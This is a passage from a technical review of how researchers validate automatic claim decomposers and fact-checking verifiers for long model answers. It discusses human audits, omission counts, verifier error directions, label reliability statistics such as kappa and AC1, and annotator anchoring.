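|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* | Identify missing claims | Whole answer | They have to notice every omission unaided |
| *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* | Say whether any verifiable fact is missing | Sentence | Losing one detail counts the same as losing five |
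| Wright and colleagues | Count missing claims that are relevant to the topic | About three sentences | Nobody can check which claims they meant |
| Mitra and colleagues | Rate coverage as low, medium or high | A complex claim | The rating doesn't say how much is missing |

The counting method comes from Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study of how varied the claims in models' answers are. Two annotators, who did not know which of three prompts had produced each list, rated the quality of claims from 100 passages on a five-point scale, where 5 meant that the passage contained the claim and no context was missing. For another 100 cases, they estimated how many relevant claims were missing and were told not to write those claims down. The two annotators' quality ratings correlated at 0.74, and their counts of missing claims at 0.58.

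That fits the idea that omissions are harder to judge, but the evidence is mixed. In the audit of four decomposers, kappa was no lower for completeness than for coherence (whether a claim that is present is faithful). Counts can also hide disagreement, because two annotators who both write "1" may have different claims in mind.

Lists would be more useful than counts because their overlap shows how much both annotators missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by capturing, marking and recapturing:

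estimated omissions = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both

If one annotator lists six omissions, another lists five, and three are on both lists, the estimated total number of omissions is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together they found eight, so both missed about two. The formula assumes that the annotators find omissions independently. In practice both will spot the obvious ones, which makes the estimate too low, but it is still better than treating eight as the total.

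Another option is for people to write their own list of claims before they see the model's, so they aren't tempted to accept whatever the model produced. Mitra and colleagues also had human annotators write the final subclaims for 733 complex claims, but only after reviewing all the subclaims that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 had proposed. Annotators who start from a model's draft will probably correct errors more reliably than they add missing claims.

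Even with a human reference list, a decomposer's score depends on how the researcher matches its claims to that list. Tran and colleagues compared the claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced from 100 compound Wikipedia sentences with the sentences that human editors had split the originals into. Gemini scored 0.87 when each claim could match whichever reference sentence was closest, and 0.57 when each reference sentence could be used only once. The claims were the same in both cases, but one-to-one matching penalised finer splitting.

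Coverage also depends on what annotators think is worth extracting. The five-criteria audit counts only verifiable facts, and Wright and colleagues count only claims about the topic. These limits are sensible for a biography, but in a critique they would let a decomposer drop "the wrong year is the most serious fault" and still get a perfect coverage score.

### Do automatic measures agree with people?

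Human audits are slow, so several teams have tried to automate them. Wright and colleagues gave a model judge the same two tasks as their annotators, whose disagreements a third person had settled. The judge's correlation with the settled labels was 0.60 for quality and 0.68 for missing claims.

The second figure is higher than the 0.58 between the two annotators, but this doesn't show that the judge is better than a person. Settled labels are less noisy than one person's, so they are easier to correlate with. With 100 cases, the 95% intervals also overlap (0.56 to 0.77 for the judge, 0.43 to 0.70 for the annotators). The judge meets Arawjo's threshold of 0.4 for the squared correlation on missing claims (0.46) but falls slightly short on quality (0.36).

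A judge that always reported half the true number of missing claims would correlate perfectly with the true counts, so correlation doesn't test whether its counts are right on average. The judge can therefore help to choose between prompts, but its absolute counts need checking.

Choosing between prompts is what Wright and colleagues used it for, on 6,000 cases:

| Prompt | Quality (1 to 5) | Missing claims |
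|---|---|---|
| Short request for a list of facts | 4.58 | 0.06 |
| Detailed instructions to stay faithful and on topic | 4.67 | 0.24 |
| The detailed instructions plus three examples | 4.69 | 0.25 |

The detailed prompts scored about a tenth of a point higher on quality than the short prompt but dropped four times as many claims. Some of those omissions may reflect disagreements about relevance, since the detailed prompts included an instruction to leave out anything off topic. The team still chose the prompt with examples because they needed faithful claims more than complete lists. Someone measuring the recall of a critique might well choose the short prompt.

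Mitra and colleagues tested a model judge and a set of statistical scores, based on named entities and similarity of meaning, against human ratings. The correlations varied widely:

| Criterion | Model judge | Statistical score |
|---|---|---|
| One fact per subclaim | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Clear enough to check alone | 0.14 | not computed |
| Nothing fabricated | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Full coverage | 0.43 | 0.61 |
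| No redundancy | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The judge was almost useless at recognising unclear claims, the most common error in the 410-claim audit. On coverage, the statistical score did better than the model. These tests used synthetic data that the team had designed to include many kinds of error, so they probably overstate how well both the score and the model perform. On the real benchmark, the automatic coverage scores averaged about 2.9 out of 3 for both decomposers, and outputs are harder to rank when nearly all of them are good.

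Mitra and colleagues also give an example of fabrication that would be hard to detect with a similarity score. The source predicts a level of sales if growth in 2024 is the same as in 2023, but the subclaim states that growth in 2024 is the same as in 2023. The subclaim takes almost every word from the source but turns a condition into an assertion.

Tran and colleagues approximate coverage with a simpler measure, the share of names, dates and numbers in the source that appear in at least one extracted claim. It needs no reference list or judge. But the extracted claims can include a name and still omit what the source said about it. If a decomposer reduces the second sentence of the penicillin critique to "The answer does not mention Florey and Chain", the score is perfect because both names remain, even though the point about the usable drug is missing.

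The main measure, Semantic-F1, compares the extracted claims with a reference list, using vectors that represent each claim's meaning. To test it against human judgment, annotators were shown 82 pairs of decompositions that Semantic-F1 and an older measure based on shared words ranked differently. Both decompositions in a pair came from the same text, and annotators judged which was more faithful and more useful for fact-checking. Agreement between annotators was reasonable (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.619).

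Semantic-F1 agreed with the majority on 45 pairs and the older measure on 34, with three ties. That is 57% of the decided pairs, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 67%, so the result is compatible with no difference. The paper reports a rank correlation with human preference of +0.13 (p = 0.22) and says the sample was too small. Reliably detecting a true rate of 57% would take about 400 pairs. The study left out every pair on which the two measures agreed, so it can't show how often Semantic-F1 matches human preference overall.

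Vector similarity can also be high between claims with opposite meanings. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and its negation. They used a smaller model than the one behind Semantic-F1, but a measure of this type could easily give a high score to a claim whose meaning the decomposer had reversed.

The best-validated automatic check in *CREDENCE* uses grammar to find claims that still contain two statements. On 200 outputs that the authors had labelled by hand, 94% of the claims it flagged did contain two statements, and it caught 90% of all such claims.

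DecMetrics has the weakest link to human judgment. Huang defines completeness as the probability, according to a small trained model, that the extracted claims together support the original text. Correctness is the share of extracted claims that the original supports. The model was 99.1% accurate on its test set, but the test examples came from the same procedure as the training data. A language model split summaries of 180 Wikipedia articles into claims and checked the results. Huang then created bad examples by deleting claims from a complete list or by pairing a text with claims from elsewhere in the decomposition. Neither kind of bad example resembles the error of restating a condition as a fact. On two standard collections of human-labelled sentence pairs, the model's accuracy was 83% and 72%, while an off-the-shelf model reached about 94% on both.

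High scores on completeness and correctness are also easy to get. Huang notes that a decomposer that returns its input unchanged will do well on both, so DecMetrics includes a third measure that rewards many distinct claims. The decomposers that Huang trained using all three measures scored above 91% on completeness and 98% on correctness, but low on the third. The benchmark texts averaged only about 1.5 claims each, so the decomposers had little to split and little content to lose.

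### What three missing claims can establish

Most teams could run an audit the size of the 410-claim one. The answers in that audit contained about 412 claims, counting the 409 that the decomposer extracted faithfully and the three it missed. The omission rate is therefore 0.7%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.1%. If the decomposer had been dropping 5% of claims at random, the readers should have found about 20 omissions, and finding only three would be extremely unlikely. The audit therefore rules out a gross failure on text like this.

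The interval treats the claims as independent, but they came from only 15 answers. With 27 claims per answer and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each answer, the design effect is 3.6, which raises the upper limit from 2.1% to nearly 5%. Fifteen answers are also too few to include every kind of text. If one answer in ten contained something the decomposer handles badly, such as a table or a long quotation, a sample of 15 would have a 21% chance of including no such answer.

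Neither interval allows for omissions that the readers overlooked. A simple way to estimate how many they miss is to secretly delete some claims from the lists and count how many deletions they notice. If they catch 15 out of 20, three reported omissions suggest about four real ones. None of these audits describes such a test. It would be especially useful when the readers are the authors, who usually wrote or chose the prompt and know what it should extract.

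The choice of text also limits the audit, and adding more readers would not fix this. Biographies and descriptions of mountains consist mostly of short factual sentences, from which models extract claims easily. Tran and colleagues used a different prompt to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that produced the 410 claims, on two kinds of text. It kept all the names, dates and numbers in 1,000 compound sentences from Wikipedia, but only 84% of them in 1,000 compound sentences built from news headlines and summaries. Some of the missing 16% may have been present in a form that the string matching missed. But much of it was probably lost, because the share rose to 99.8% when the researchers sent the model a list of what was missing and asked it to try again.

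## Human audits of the verifier: agreement and the direction of its errors

When people and a verifier label the same claims, the two kinds of disagreement need separate counts, because the overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the verifier's errors raise or lower a score. A **false acceptance**, a claim that the verifier accepts and people reject, raises precision, while a **false rejection**, a claim that the verifier rejects and people accept, lowers it.

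Audits report these errors in two ways. Some give sensitivity and specificity, the shares of human-labeled true and false claims that the verifier labels correctly. Others give the share of the verifier's acceptances, and of its rejections, that people confirm. These confirmation rates depend on what share of the claims are true. For the verifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, people will confirm 91% of its acceptances and 77% of its rejections if 70% of claims are true. If only 30% are true, they will confirm 66% of its acceptances and 95% of its rejections.

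### The 300-claim audit of VeriScore

The October 2026 paper *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* used VeriScore to compare ways of training models to be more accurate. Two of its authors then independently labelled 300 of the claims that VeriScore had extracted and checked. For each claim, they saw the prompt, the source sentence, the sentences around it, and up to ten web search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They had to judge the claim from the evidence, not their own knowledge.

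Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, for example, VeriScore extracted bare song titles such as "One Moment More" as claims and labelled them supported. Such items have no correct label, but they still count towards precision.

The annotators gave the same label to 203 claims, and VeriScore matched them on 84% of these (a kappa of 0.65). They confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. These percentages imply roughly the following counts:

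| | People: supported | People: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore accepted | 118 | 4 |
| VeriScore rejected | 28 | 53 |

The verifier made about seven false rejections for every false acceptance, and the paper concludes that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, an underestimate. This strictness seems to depend on the evidence as well as the verifier. When the same verifier checked biography claims against Wikipedia, the annotators confirmed 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections.

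### Why 57% is not an estimate

VeriScore accepted about 35% of the claims in biographies by the untrained model. If the confirmation rates from the audit held there, the true share would be much higher:

true share = 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.57

The second term is the 35% of rejections that people would overturn, and it accounts for nearly all of the difference.

The sample can't support 57% as an estimate, though. The researchers split the claims evenly between VeriScore's two verdicts and between two automatic labels for relevance to the prompt. The formula corrects for the even split of verdicts by weighting them by their real frequency, but the even split of relevance labels gives off-topic claims more weight than they have in real answers. A third of the sample also came from general questions, where VeriScore accepted about 60% of claims, and a sixth came from a model that answers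 biography prompts with a word or two.

A bigger problem is that the 97% and 65% describe only the claims on which the annotators agreed. About 122 of the roughly 150 accepted claims in the sample ended up in this consensus set, but only about 81 of the roughly 150 rejected ones. The rest dropped out because the annotators disagreed, one of them gave no usable label, or the item wasn't a claim. The excluded items are presumably the harder cases, so there is little reason to expect the same 65% among them.

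The true share in the example could be anywhere from about 40%, if none of the missing claims were supported, to about 76%, if all of them were. Even the lower figure is above 35%, though neither figure allows for sampling error or the unusual mix of texts. The audit is therefore good evidence that VeriScore was too strict, but weak evidence of how much.

### Strict and lenient judges

Models given the same instructions can reject very different shares of claims. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro made while citing YouTube videos. Three model judges checked each claim against the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. GPT-5.2 rejected 12% to 19% of claims, depending on the subject area, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rejected 4% to 7%. Most of GPT-5.2's rejections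 were for overstatement, where a claim goes somewhat further than the video.

Two people labelled separate samples of about 100 claims each. The reported results imply these errors:

| Judge | False acceptances (first / second annotator) | False rejections (first / second annotator) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 / 1 | 12 / 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14 / 7 | 6 / 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not reported / 0 | not reported / 5 |

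GPT-5.2 was too strict by both annotators' standards, and Grok was too lenient. Their agreement rates with the first annotator don't show this difference because they were similar, at 82% (18 mistakes) and 80% (20 mistakes).

Gemini's good results don't show that its low rejection rate is right, because each sample included only about 50 claims that it had accepted. The other half were claims it had rejected, although it rejected only about 5% of claims overall. The second annotator found no errors among the accepted claims, but that is still compatible with an error rate of up to 7%. Since Gemini accepts about 95% of claims, correcting errors at that rate would more than double its figure for unsupported claims. The most relevant claims here are those that GPT-5.2 rejects and Gemini accepts. They make up about a tenth of the total, so each sample probably contained around five.

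The errors all went in one direction in a clinical study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*. Fourteen models answered medical questions and backed up their claims with word-for-word quotes from guidelines. A judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then decided whether the quotes supported each claim fully, partially or not at all. Two of the authors labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's labels:

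- The judge had called 30 claims fully supported, and both annotators agreed on all of them.
- It had called another 30 partially supported. One annotator thought 4 of these were fully supported, and the other thought 5 were.
- It had called 10 unsupported or contradicted. The annotators thought that 2 and 3 of these had at least partial support.

The judge agreed closely with both annotators (kappa was 0.86 with one and 0.81 with the other), but its errors affect models unequally, because a model with many "partial" verdicts gains more when they are corrected. The judge found full support for 79% of GPT-5 mini's quoted claims and 38% of Claude Opus 5's, and rated nearly all the rest partial. If 15% of the partial verdicts should have been full, as the annotators' labels suggest, the figures become 82% and 47%, and the gap shrinks from 41 points to 35.

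Zhang and colleagues also tried other judges. Grok 4.3 found full support for 328 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 612 claims, compared with DeepSeek's 450, so it must have rejected at least 27% of the claims that DeepSeek accepted. Nobody compared Grok's labels with human ones. But the annotators confirmed all 30 of DeepSeek's acceptances that they checked, so it is unlikely that more than about 12% of DeepSeek's acceptances are wrong. When Grok rejected a claim that DeepSeek accepted, Grok was therefore probably wrong in most cases, at least by these annotators' standards.

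How strict a verifier can be depends on its use. *GANDR* (2026) describes a checker for legal answers, which two project collaborators tested on 148 claims without seeing its verdicts. The checker caught 87.5% of the claims that people thought needed attention, and about 80% of its warnings were justified. That seems fine for a lawyer who will read the flagged claims anyway. But counting every flag as an error would give too high a total, because the false alarms outnumber the misses.

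Poor reference labels can make an overly strict verifier look better than it is. *AtomCite* (2026) tests verifiers on citations to individual pages of long documents. One verifier, which read only text extracted from the page images, caught over 99% of the errors but also rejected nearly half of the claims that people considered supported. AtomCite's own verifier, which looked at the images, caught 97% to 99% of the errors with the fewest false alarms. The text-only verifier ranked above AtomCite's against the original automatic labels, because many of those labels also marked supported claims as unsupported, but it ranked below AtomCite's in the blind human audit.

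### When cancelling errors are safe

In the original FActScore validation, the LLaMA verifier's errors cancelled on two of the three sets of biographies but not on the third. Min and colleagues reported an automatic estimate within 2 percentage points of the human score, but neither of their verifiers came that close on all three sets. They reached that accuracy by choosing the better verifier for each set, which someone scoring a new model couldn't do without human labels.

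In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) rely more explicitly on disagreements cancelling out. They had models write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and used GPT-4.1 nano to check a sample against Wikipedia. For GPT-5 mini's articles, the judge labelled 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% "insufficient", meaning that the evidence didn't settle them. One person then reviewed 99 verdicts, 33 of each kind, and labelled 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. Because the person counted only four more supported claims than the judge, they argue that disagreements on single claims largely cancel and that the 68.4% is robust.

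This argument doesn't work, because the sample has a very different mix of verdicts from the articles. A wrong "refuted" verdict counts as much as a wrong "supported" one in the sample, even though "supported" verdicts are more than fifty times as common as "refuted" ones in the articles. The reviewer confirmed 29 of the 33 "supported" verdicts (87.9%) and 31 of the 33 "insufficient" ones (93.9%). Applying those rates to the articles' mix gives a supported share of only 60% to 62%, so the judge appears to overcount supported claims by 6 to 8 points, rather than slightly undercount them as the sample seemed to show.

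That correction is rough as well. The reviewer checked only 33 "supported" verdicts, so the true confirmation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 97%. The reviewer also saw each verdict before deciding whether to agree, which probably raised agreement. The published numbers don't quite match either, because the reviewer reportedly confirmed 81.8% of the "refuted" verdicts, or 27 of 33, but the reviewer's total for that label is only 24.

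Verifier errors that cancel out are safe to ignore if people label a random sample of the same claims and the researcher only needs the overall total. A balanced sample can also work, as long as the researcher reweights the results to match the real mix of claims. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which audits models' exam answers, grouped the answers by the models' stated confidence and estimated overall accuracy with little bias.

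The judge's errors can distort comparisons between groups with different mixes of verdicts. Saeed and Razniewski generated their articles by following links outward from a first topic, and the share of unverifiable claims rose from 4% one link away to 43% six links away. Suppose the reviewer would confirm each type of verdict at the same rate at every distance, and that the claims whose "insufficient" verdicts were overturned were really supported. The judge would then overstate the supported share by about 11 points one link away but only 4 points six links away, so its errors would account for about 7 points of the apparent decline in support.

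False rejections in one critique can offset false acceptances in another when their scores are averaged, but the score for each critique can still be wrong.

### Important claims, longer sources and added context

A verifier's average accuracy can also hide weakness on the claims that matter most. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* introduces JSFactCheckBench, a set of 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators labelled each claim using web pages from approved sources and marked whether it answered the question directly. For the question "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", a direct claim would be that the call is generally free, and a supplementary one would be that the hospital may charge for treatment.

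Six models then checked the claims that could be judged, each time reading the web page that the annotators had used. All six were less accurate on the direct claims:

| Verifier | Direct claims | Supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% |
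| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% |

The gap is statistically significant for the first three models. The two groups had nearly the same shares of supported, refuted and undecided claims, so a different mix of labels doesn't explain it. Supplementary claims outnumber direct ones by about 2.5 to 1, so they dominate the average. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy but did worse on direct claims than the three models closest to it. If the same is true of critiques, a verifier will be least reliable on the critic's main point, and a score that weights all claims equally will barely reflect this.

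The amount of text the models had to read also affected their macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. When the models received only the passage that settled the claim, they all scored between 0.69 and 0.77. Reading a longer stretch of the page lowered their scores by 0.03 to 0.12. When they had to choose among extracts from up to ten pages, the scores of the four smaller open models generally fell further, with Llama-3.1-Swallow dropping to 0.46, while GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 stayed at about 0.70. A validation study that supplies the right passage will therefore overestimate how well a weak verifier would do with real search results.

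Adding the original question and the full answer had a larger effect. It made the open models more likely to label claims supported, apparently because they took the answer as evidence for itself. The prompt told the models to use the added text only to restore lost context, but when LLM-jp-4 also had the right passage, the share of claims it labelled supported rose from 54% to 93%. The annotators considered only 53% supported, so at least 40% of all the claims were false acceptances, and the model's specificity was at most about 15%. GPT-5.1's macro-F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and Sonnet 5's hardly changed. It is probably safer to write the missing context into the claim than to show a small verifier the whole text.

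### Current results on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact, a standard benchmark for verifiers, combines 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. Its main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. *GauntletScore* (November 2026) reported an average of 79.5%, which matches the best published checkers and corresponds to a J of 0.59.

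The average covers a wide range of results. *GauntletScore* reached 90.6% on the REVEAL dataset (a J of 0.81) but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions (a J of 0.20). A J of 0.20 would shrink a 10-point gap between two critics to 2 points. Critiques of technical work are probably closer to ExpertQA than to the easier datasets.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which way a verifier errs. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compares Jev, a verifier that doesn't generate text, with a frontier language model called Astra on the same benchmark. People labelled 60.0% of the claims supported. Jev accepted 58.4% and Astra 49.7%. Together with the reported accuracies, these figures imply the following errors per 100 claims:

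| Verifier | False rejections | False acceptances | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 11 | 9 | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Astra | 16 | 6 | 78.4% | 79.6% |

Jev has higher ordinary accuracy and Astra has higher balanced accuracy, each by about a point or less, but the choice between them matters more than those margins suggest. Jev is much better for estimating the overall share of supported claims, because its errors nearly cancel on this mix of claims, while Astra's estimate is 10 points too low. Astra is better for catching individual false claims, because it lets through about a third fewer of them.

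## How far the human labels can be trusted

Tests such as LLM-AggreFact count every disagreement with a human label as the verifier's mistake, but the label may be wrong, or the claim may be so ambiguous that careful people would disagree about it. Someone therefore has to check the labels before blaming the verifier for a poor result, such as *GauntletScore*'s 60% on ExpertQA.

### Rechecking 1,749 benchmark items

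In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did this for a sample from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. A language model first discarded about 42% of the statements as unclear or impossible to verify on their own. After further filtering and balancing, 1,749 items remained, each with a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement.

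The team couldn't reread everything, so it narrowed the set with models:

- Four models checked every item and explained their verdicts. On 40% of items, at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
- GPT-4o-mini then judged those explanations on whether they covered the whole statement, whether the verdict followed from the reasoning, and whether each step was justified.
- People reviewed the items where an explanation passed all three checks. There were 344 of these, or 19.7% of the set.

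Two of the paper's authors (from a group of five) read each item along with the model's explanation. They said whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, the original label counted as wrong. If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, the model was wrong. Everything else counted as ambiguous. The two readers agreed on only 52.4% of items in the first round, so the team went back over 171 disagreements that could have been slips. The final counts were:

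| Outcome | Items | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

When a model's answer differed from the label and came with a good argument, the label was clearly right only one time in five. Ambiguity most often came from an incomplete or indirect document, such as one that never gives a person's full name. Other ambiguous cases depended on background knowledge, such as whether a reader should know that "Red Devils" means Manchester United.

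Going by the published counts, at least 69 of the 117 corrections changed "not supported" to "supported", so the original annotators were more often too strict than too lenient. Of the 100 ExpertQA items, 14 were ambiguous and at least 7 had the wrong label. Bad labels may therefore explain much of the low scores on ExpertQA. However, Seo and colleagues warn against applying their rates to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the sample.

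Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items raised every verifier's macro-F1 and reordered four of the nine that the team compared:

| Verifier | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 → 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 → 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 → 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 → 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 → 4 |

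MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell three places in the ranking. Some of that drop may come from the method, because an ambiguous item could enter the review only if at least one of the four flagging models disagreed with its label. Any model that resembles those four will therefore do badly on the ambiguous items and gain when they are removed. On these items o1 scored 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9, both far below chance. The ranking excludes the four flagging models, but two of them are from OpenAI, as is o1.

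### What kappa and AC1 measure

Even experts in the right field often disagree about criticisms of scientific papers. Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate 908 of the criticisms in their study:

| Question | Criticisms | Agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
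| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

By the usual verbal scale, a kappa of 0.28 is "fair" and an AC1 of 0.82 is "almost perfect". Both come from the same labels and the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance. Kappa assumes that two people who guess would each still use the labels as often as the real raters did. About 89% of the labels were "correct", so two such guessers would agree 0.89² + 0.11² = 80% of the time. That leaves little room for improvement:

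kappa = (0.858 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.28

AC1 assumes that raters guess only on hard items, and it treats lopsided labels as a sign that few items are hard. For two labels, its chance agreement is 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%:

AC1 = (0.858 − 0.196) / (1 − 0.196) = 0.82

Kappa can be low when nearly all the labels are the same, even if raters rarely differ, which is why Kim and colleagues prefer AC1. But AC1 approaches the raw agreement rate as one label becomes rare, so it can be high even when raters disagree about which claims should get the rare label.

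The "incorrect" label is rare, but it is the important one for testing a verifier. The published figures imply that both experts called about 743 criticisms correct, both called about 36 incorrect, and they disagreed on 129. When one expert said "correct", the other agreed 92% of the time, but when one said "incorrect", the other agreed only 36% of the time.

The gap is wider when human and AI reviews are separated. The second expert agreed with about 20% of the "incorrect" labels on criticisms by human reviewers, compared with 54% on those by AI reviewers. AC1 is similar for the two groups (0.81 for human reviewers and 0.84 for AI reviewers), but kappa is much lower for human reviewers (0.12, compared with 0.47).

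The instructions probably contributed. They told the scientists to choose "not correct" if they had any slight doubt, and no training session settled how much doubt that meant. Many of the labels also concern judgment rather than fact. For *PremiseCheck*, GPT-5.5 sorted 178 criticisms that these experts had called incorrect. It attributed 65 to factual errors and 92 to matters of judgment, and marked 21 as unclear. Two people who repeated the sorting differed on 38 of the criticisms.

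Agreement figures also can't show which way the experts err. Suppose the two experts are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently. The counts above then fit two very different situations:

- The experts err equally often in both directions. Each is wrong about 8% of the time, and only about 4% of the criticisms are really incorrect. A perfect verifier would reject just a third of the criticisms that one expert had called incorrect, so its specificity would look like 0.33.
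- The experts overlook faults but never invent them. Each catches about 36% of the incorrect criticisms, which make up 31% of the total. A perfect verifier would reject many criticisms that an expert had passed, so its sensitivity would look like 0.78.

### SAFE and "superhuman" checking

In 2024, Google DeepMind argued that its verifier, SAFE, was better than the people who had labelled the data. SAFE splits a text into facts and checks each one with Google searches. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE matched human labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. It also cost about a twentieth as much as human checkers.

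If the 76% holds for all the disagreements, SAFE was right on at most 93% of the facts and the annotators on at most 79%. These are upper limits because the sample contained only disagreements, so it excluded any facts that both got wrong.

The researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) had already criticised the human baselines in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, some of which came from five crowdworkers voting on 100 test items. Crowdworkers can be a weak baseline. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* by Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), crowdworkers judged whether texts were consistent with their sources, and their agreement was little better than chance (a kappa of 0.07). Two experts reached 0.49 before discussing their answers, even though they judged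 harder items, where models had disagreed with the labels.

Experts can also judge claims poorly. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The team included hidden claims with known answers, most of which it made by inserting an error into a real sentence. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. They would have scored higher by rejecting everything, because about 84% of the hidden claims in the test set were false. The result therefore mainly reflects how often they missed planted errors, and their accuracy on an ordinary mix of claims could be quite different. SAFE also did poorly on this material, with 55.9% accuracy on the whole test set.

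### When annotators see the model's answer first

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far a model's suggestions pull human labels towards the model's own. In a preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy, some with suggested tags and some without. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the majority labels of people who worked unaided, and 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

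GPT-4's tags were the same in both cases. Agreement between annotators also rose, which would have made the biased labels look more reliable. The suggestions didn't save time. Theme-tagging is subjective, and crowdworkers may defer to a model more than experts do, so the effect on factual claims could be smaller.

The known answers in *DeepFact* make it possible to separate being influenced from being misled. After working alone, the specialists reviewed a model's verdicts and evidence. The published percentages correspond to these counts for the 143 hidden claims:

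| Specialist at first | Model | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The model's evidence led specialists to correct 32 mistakes and make 4 new ones. After two more rounds with stronger verifiers, accuracy reached 90.9%. Reviewing the evidence evidently improves labels, at least when the model is often right. But no specialist corrected a claim that the model had also got wrong, so labels made this way will tend not to reveal the verifier's own mistakes.

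An earlier label can also sway a model adjudicator. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed model judges a wrong earlier label as background information. The label blocked 48% of the corrections the judges would otherwise have made and turned about 10% of their correct judgments into the wrong label. Telling the judges to disregard it did not reduce the overall effect.

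### Merging several labels into one

The rule for combining annotators' labels can make the same verifier look strict or lenient. Nahum and colleagues compared a majority vote with a strict rule, under which a text fails if any one of three annotators rejects it. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are true and each annotator independently labels 90% of claims correctly. A majority vote marks about 69 claims as supported, while the strict rule marks about 51. A perfect verifier would appear to make about 19 false acceptances when judged against the strict labels.

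*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* kept only the claims on which all annotators agreed, which removes many of the hard cases. Having annotators discuss their disagreements keeps those cases, but agreement after discussion is a poor measure of reliability. In Nahum and colleagues' study, discussion raised the kappa between two experts from 0.49 to 0.85. This shows that the two could settle most of their differences, but not that another pair would reach the same answers.

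Readers often can't find out which rule a study used. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long generated texts. They gave credit for any mention of an item, however brief:

| Detail | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Number of samples labelled | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
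| Instructions to annotators | about 50% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| How disagreements were resolved | about 30% |
| Procedures to ensure quality | 22% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details on Mei and colleagues' list. They saw no clear improvement in reporting among papers that used the human labels to test model judges. In those papers, mistakes in the labels carry over into the judge's measured accuracy.

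The lack of power analysis is a practical problem because the median sample was 170. If 10% of 170 claims are false, a verifier's specificity has to be estimated from only 17 claims. A verifier that rejects 13 of them has a specificity of 76%, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 90%.

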